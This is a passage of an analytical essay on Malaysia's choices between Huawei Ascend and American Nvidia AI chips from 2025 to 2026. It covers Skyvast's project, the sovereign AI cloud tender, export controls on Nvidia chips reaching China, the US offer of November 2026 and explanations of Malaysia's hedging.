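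Sacks could fairly reply that a small first deployment matters because it gives Huawei a reference customer and local engineers who know its software. Huawei did keep trying to sell abroad. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), its cloud division opened a computing service based on the newer Ascend 950 to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, eighteen months after Sacks wrote that the Chinese stack "is here". In September 2026, Bloomberg still knew of no foreign government that had officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

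BIS announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule and the Ascend warning on the same day, so Malaysia's retraction does little to settle the argument about the rule. Malaysia may have backed away because American chips had become easier to get, because Huawei's had become riskier to use, or for both reasons. Domino Theory took the retraction as a sign that rescinding the rule was wise, since Malaysia had much to lose if Washington restricted its chip supply.

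### What became of Skyvast's project

Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that it was unclear whether the project would go ahead, and Developing Telecoms could not establish whether Skyvast would continue with another maker's chips. CRN Asia wrote that the private initiative "proceeds" but gave no source or details.

No later record of the project has come to light, either of a chip delivery or of a cancellation. The eight-chip system may still be working, since a private company can run a few servers without attracting press coverage. A deployment of all 3,000 chips, which Skyvast had planned to have running by the end of 2026, would be harder to overlook.

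## Malaysia's choices between US and Chinese AI hardware since the retraction

After news coverage of Skyvast's project stopped, the Malaysian government began planning a larger system. In its 2026 budget it set aside RM2 billion (about US$490 million) for a sovereign AI cloud, a computing service inside Malaysia for the state's data. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for it. In November Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump announced plans to involve American companies. By early December neither government had named a supplier.

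### What Malaysia gets from each country

Malaysia's data centre industry relies mainly on American chips and investment. US firms built much of the country's AI capacity, according to TNW. Oracle's planned site needs far more Nvidia chips than the number of Huawei chips Skyvast proposed to buy. YTL completed an Nvidia-powered site in Johor, the state next to Singapore, in October 2025. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, which is about sixty times the budget of the sovereign cloud.

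Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 were operating in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026). Any of the other 62 that are meant for AI still need chips, which their owners will have to buy under whatever rules the US government sets. Mustaffa found that investors and lenders were already reassessing the risk that month.

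China is a source of customers as well as hardware. In 2024 Malaysia's trade minister said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about RM10 billion on an AI hub in the country. Chinese companies also rent computing power in Malaysian data centres, often because they want Nvidia chips that they cannot buy at home. A data centre in Johor that replaced its Nvidia chips with Ascends would probably lose Chinese tenants too, since they can rent Ascends in China.

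Huawei's hardware makes more sense for systems that Malaysia would use itself. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) points to Huawei's "steep discounts" during a global memory shortage that is making computing power expensive and could last through 2030. A second supplier would also partly protect Malaysia from US licensing rules, which Washington tightened in November 2026.

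Malaysia's dealings with Huawei go beyond AI chips. In July 2026 its National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary on cryptography, joint research, training and threat-intelligence sharing. Anwar attended the signing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). A government that trusts Huawei with part of its cyber defence is unlikely to reject the company's chips on security grounds alone.

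### Nvidia chips reaching China

Washington also complained that Nvidia chips were passing through Malaysia to China. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's law minister told reporters that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

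In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home. The usual export controls could not stop this, because no chip left Malaysia.

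MITI responded on 14 July 2025 with a directive under the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export control law. The directive, which took effect the same day, requires a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or to move them through the country in transit or transhipment. MITI also reminded companies of the Act's catch-all clause, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. A company that knows or has reason to suspect that such goods will be misused, or used for a restricted activity, must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. MITI was still considering whether to add the chips to the control list.

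The directive requires a trader to get a permit to ship Nvidia servers from Johor to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same servers in Johor without one. The directive also does not restrict Ascend chips, which Huawei makes in China.

The directive's limits became clear in November 2026, after allegations that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, might have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had no plans to investigate. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

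At the same event, Johari set out plans for a law to fill part of this gap. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs they will bring in. Malaysia would then know which chips it had, but Johari's stated aim was still to stop re-export, and a register of chips would not by itself show who was using them remotely.

Three days later the United States regulated remote use directly. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, an overseas data centre needs an American licence for its advanced chips if it provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million on BIS's measure of chip performance, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If the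 servers in the 2025 suitcase story held eight H100s each, the Chinese company had rented about three times that many. BIS also counts computing power that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary.

박, citing Bloomberg, reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia. Companies with American parents are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia if they file certain reports, so Oracle should be able to expand more easily than a local or Chinese-owned competitor.

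Johari told operators on 18 November that they should comply with American restrictions on Nvidia's chips, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. MITI had not abandoned its July 2025 position that private companies could choose Huawei's chips.

### The 2025 trade agreement

Trump and Anwar had already signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) describes the agreement as legally binding. Malaysia agreed to give American goods better access to its market, cooperate with the United States on controlling sensitive technology, align itself with American export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them.

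A government purchase of Ascend 910C chips would test that promise, since it would go against BIS's GP10 guidance. Malaysia could reply that the guidance is one agency's view of how its rules apply to Chinese factories, and that Malaysia never agreed to adopt every such view. But Malaysia has now signed an agreement on this kind of cooperation, which it had not done when Teo spoke in May 2025.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. After signing it, both governments still had to complete their own legal procedures and notify each other before it could take effect. The State Department still cited the agreement in September 2026, so Washington evidently regarded it as relevant to the Huawei question, but this does not establish that Malaysia had finished its part of the process.

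### The Huawei option for the sovereign cloud

The sovereign cloud is meant to hold government data that Malaysia does not want foreign authorities to see, including military and intelligence material. Telekom Malaysia, the state-linked telephone company, won a public tender to operate it, according to TNW's summary of Bloomberg's report. Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei technology in its cloud business, but its current AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

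People familiar with the discussions, who were not authorised to speak publicly, told Bloomberg that the government was "seriously evaluating" Huawei hardware for the programme. The chip under evaluation was the Ascend 910C, since Huawei was still making the newer Ascend 950 in limited numbers. Wang (2026) noted the next day, in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, that the number of chips was unclear and that nobody had announced a decision. At the US$20,000 per chip that Skyvast's budget implied, the whole RM2 billion would buy around 25,000 chips, but the real number would be much lower because the money must also pay for other equipment and running the service.

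Anwar's public argument for a sovereign cloud concerns the US Cloud Act of 2018, under which American courts can order a technology company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in another country. Anwar told university students in April 2026 that he did not consider the law reasonable, "but how does one argue with President Trump?" His concern is legitimate, because if Malaysia kept its defence files with Amazon or Microsoft, an American court could order the company to produce them even if they had never left Johor.

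The Cloud Act is a poor argument for Huawei's chips, though. It applies to companies that hold data, and Nvidia does not hold the data that customers process on its chips. If Telekom Malaysia ran the cloud on Nvidia hardware and no American company had access, a US court would have little basis under the Act to order disclosure of the data. Anwar's objection explains why Malaysia wanted a local operator, but the government could have had one with either make of chip.

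TNW nevertheless concludes that data, not price, is the reason for Malaysia's interest in Huawei. But one of Bloomberg's sources, who knew of conversations inside Anwar's administration, said Malaysia treated the decision as purely commercial. The commercial explanation is more convincing for the choice of chip, because Huawei was offering discounts and Telekom Malaysia's engineers already knew its equipment. The size of the discounts is not public, and Malaysia would have to weigh them against the performance of Ascend chips, which still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin. That gap matters less for a government service that mainly runs finished models than for a company trying to train a leading one.

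A State Department spokesperson replied that Malaysia was an important partner, referred to the trade agreement and warned that authoritarian regimes can manipulate or control untrusted suppliers, without naming China or Huawei. In private, American officials raised a more specific concern about Huawei equipment handling intelligence, including material that other governments had shared with Malaysia. SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips* links the American concerns to the choice of Telekom Malaysia and its partnership with Huawei. Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to travel to Washington later in September to discuss the concerns.

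This objection may be harder for Malaysia to dismiss than the export control guidance. Malaysia can dispute BIS's authority over a Chinese chip, but it has no right to other countries' intelligence, and they can share less of it. Telekom Malaysia would also take a larger legal risk than Skyvast did, because its AI service already depends on Nvidia chips.

Some on the American side also believed that US firms had not had a fair chance in the tender. According to Bloomberg, Anwar's government was discussing a second process in which Nvidia could compete more directly.

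### The American offer of November 2026

Trump and Anwar announced their plans for the sovereign cloud on 18 November 2026, three days after BIS published its new rule. The two governments described the plans differently. The White House said an American consortium "will build" the cloud for the Malaysian government, with help from SI SPARK, a US programme for Southeast Asia. ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) Stan (2026) points out in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that the White House did not name the consortium, and that several of the technology deals announced on Trump's trip were intentions, negotiations or offers.

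The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the industry regulator, promised much less. It said the two countries "intend" to cooperate, according to Astro Awani's *Malaysia, AS berhasrat jalin kerjasama sokong pembangunan Awan AI Berdaulat Malaysia*. Malaysia will decide how to design, buy and operate the cloud. American companies may take part if they go through Malaysian procurement, meet the technical and security requirements and sign the necessary agreements. Under these terms, the consortium has not yet won a contract.

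Washington also offered US$50 million, about a tenth of the programme's budget, along with technical assistance and training. The two governments still have to agree on the terms and on what the money will cover. Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026) calls the money financing, while The Business Times calls it support, so it is unclear whether Malaysia would have to repay any of it.

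In its statement, the regulator promises that the infrastructure and data will remain in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". This is apparently an answer to the Cloud Act, the American law that uses almost the same phrase to define which data a company must produce. An American consortium could meet this condition by installing the equipment and then handing it over. If it also ran the service, the problem Anwar complained about in April would return. It is unclear how Telekom Malaysia, which won the operator's role, would fit into such an arrangement.

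The announcement did not exclude Huawei. A cloud that uses American chips for some agencies and Chinese chips for others is technically possible, but the US government would be unlikely to welcome it because of the concern about shared intelligence.

### The two Huawei plans compared

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Skyvast, a private company | The government, with Telekom Malaysia as operator |
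| Chip | Ascend, model not stated | Ascend 910C |
| Size | 3,000 chips planned | RM2 billion budget, number of chips not disclosed |
| Stage | Launched with one eight-chip server, remarks on Huawei withdrawn the next day | Under evaluation, no supplier named by early December |
| US response | Public criticism from David Sacks, and a private rebuke at some point in 2025 | State Department warning, talks on intelligence, then an offer of US$50 million |

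The most important difference from 2025 is that the government is now the buyer. MITI could say then that the project belonged to a private company, but the government cannot say that about a programme in its own budget. The government also handled the matter more cautiously the second time. The Huawei option became public through unnamed sources while officials were still discussing it, so the government could drop the idea without retracting anything.

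Washington also changed its approach in 2026, adding money, training and a proposal to build the system while keeping the threat of penalties it had mainly relied on in 2025. TNW describes a similar American effort in Egypt, where Washington put together a competing offer in response to Huawei's bid to build data centres.

### Hedging, dependence or improvisation

Scholars have long called Malaysia's foreign policy "hedging". In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik used the term for a small state that cooperates with a great power while keeping options that would protect it if the relationship went wrong. Malaysia's recent conduct fits this well. In July 2025 MITI restricted the movement of American chips, as Washington wanted, and told parliament that companies could make their own choices about Huawei. A year later Anwar watched his cybersecurity agency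 sign with Huawei, and four months after that he stood with Trump to announce American involvement in the sovereign cloud.

On this reading, the government may have used the Huawei option to get a better offer from Washington. The timing supports this, since the offer came ten weeks after Bloomberg's report. But the Philippines, an American treaty ally, received a similar promise of a sovereign cloud on the same trip, and Washington was already preparing packages of AI hardware and financing for developing countries. Malaysia might have received the US$50 million even if it had never considered Huawei.

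Others put more weight on Malaysia's dependence on American chips. Domino Theory partly attributed the 2025 retraction to this dependence, and Ong's forecast for the data centre industry is based on it. Malaysia's treatment of Nvidia chips is good evidence for this explanation. AsiaOne reports that the 2025 export controls followed American pressure, and within days of the November 2026 rule's publication, Johari told operators to obey it. Dependence explains less about the sovereign cloud, for which the government was still considering the 910C more than a year after BIS had named it. Malaysia seems more willing to take risks with a RM2 billion system for its own use than with the much larger industry that needs Nvidia's chips. Even so, Washington could punish the industry for what the government buys.

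The argument that Malaysia has been improvising rests on how its institutions have worked together. In 2025 three ministries took conflicting positions on Skyvast's project. In 2026 Telekom Malaysia won a tender before the government discussed a second one that would let Nvidia compete properly. A government with a settled plan to play the two suppliers against each other would have invited both to bid from the start. Johari's remarks in November also suggest a ministry reacting to events, since he proposed a new law on the same day that he found no existing one that would let him investigate Speedmatrix.

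These explanations are compatible. Dependence on Nvidia best explains why Malaysia accepts American rules for its commercial data centres, and hedging best explains why it has kept Huawei as an option for the state. The late change to the tender looks improvised, but a minister can want good terms from both countries and still not know which chips to buy before the bids come in.
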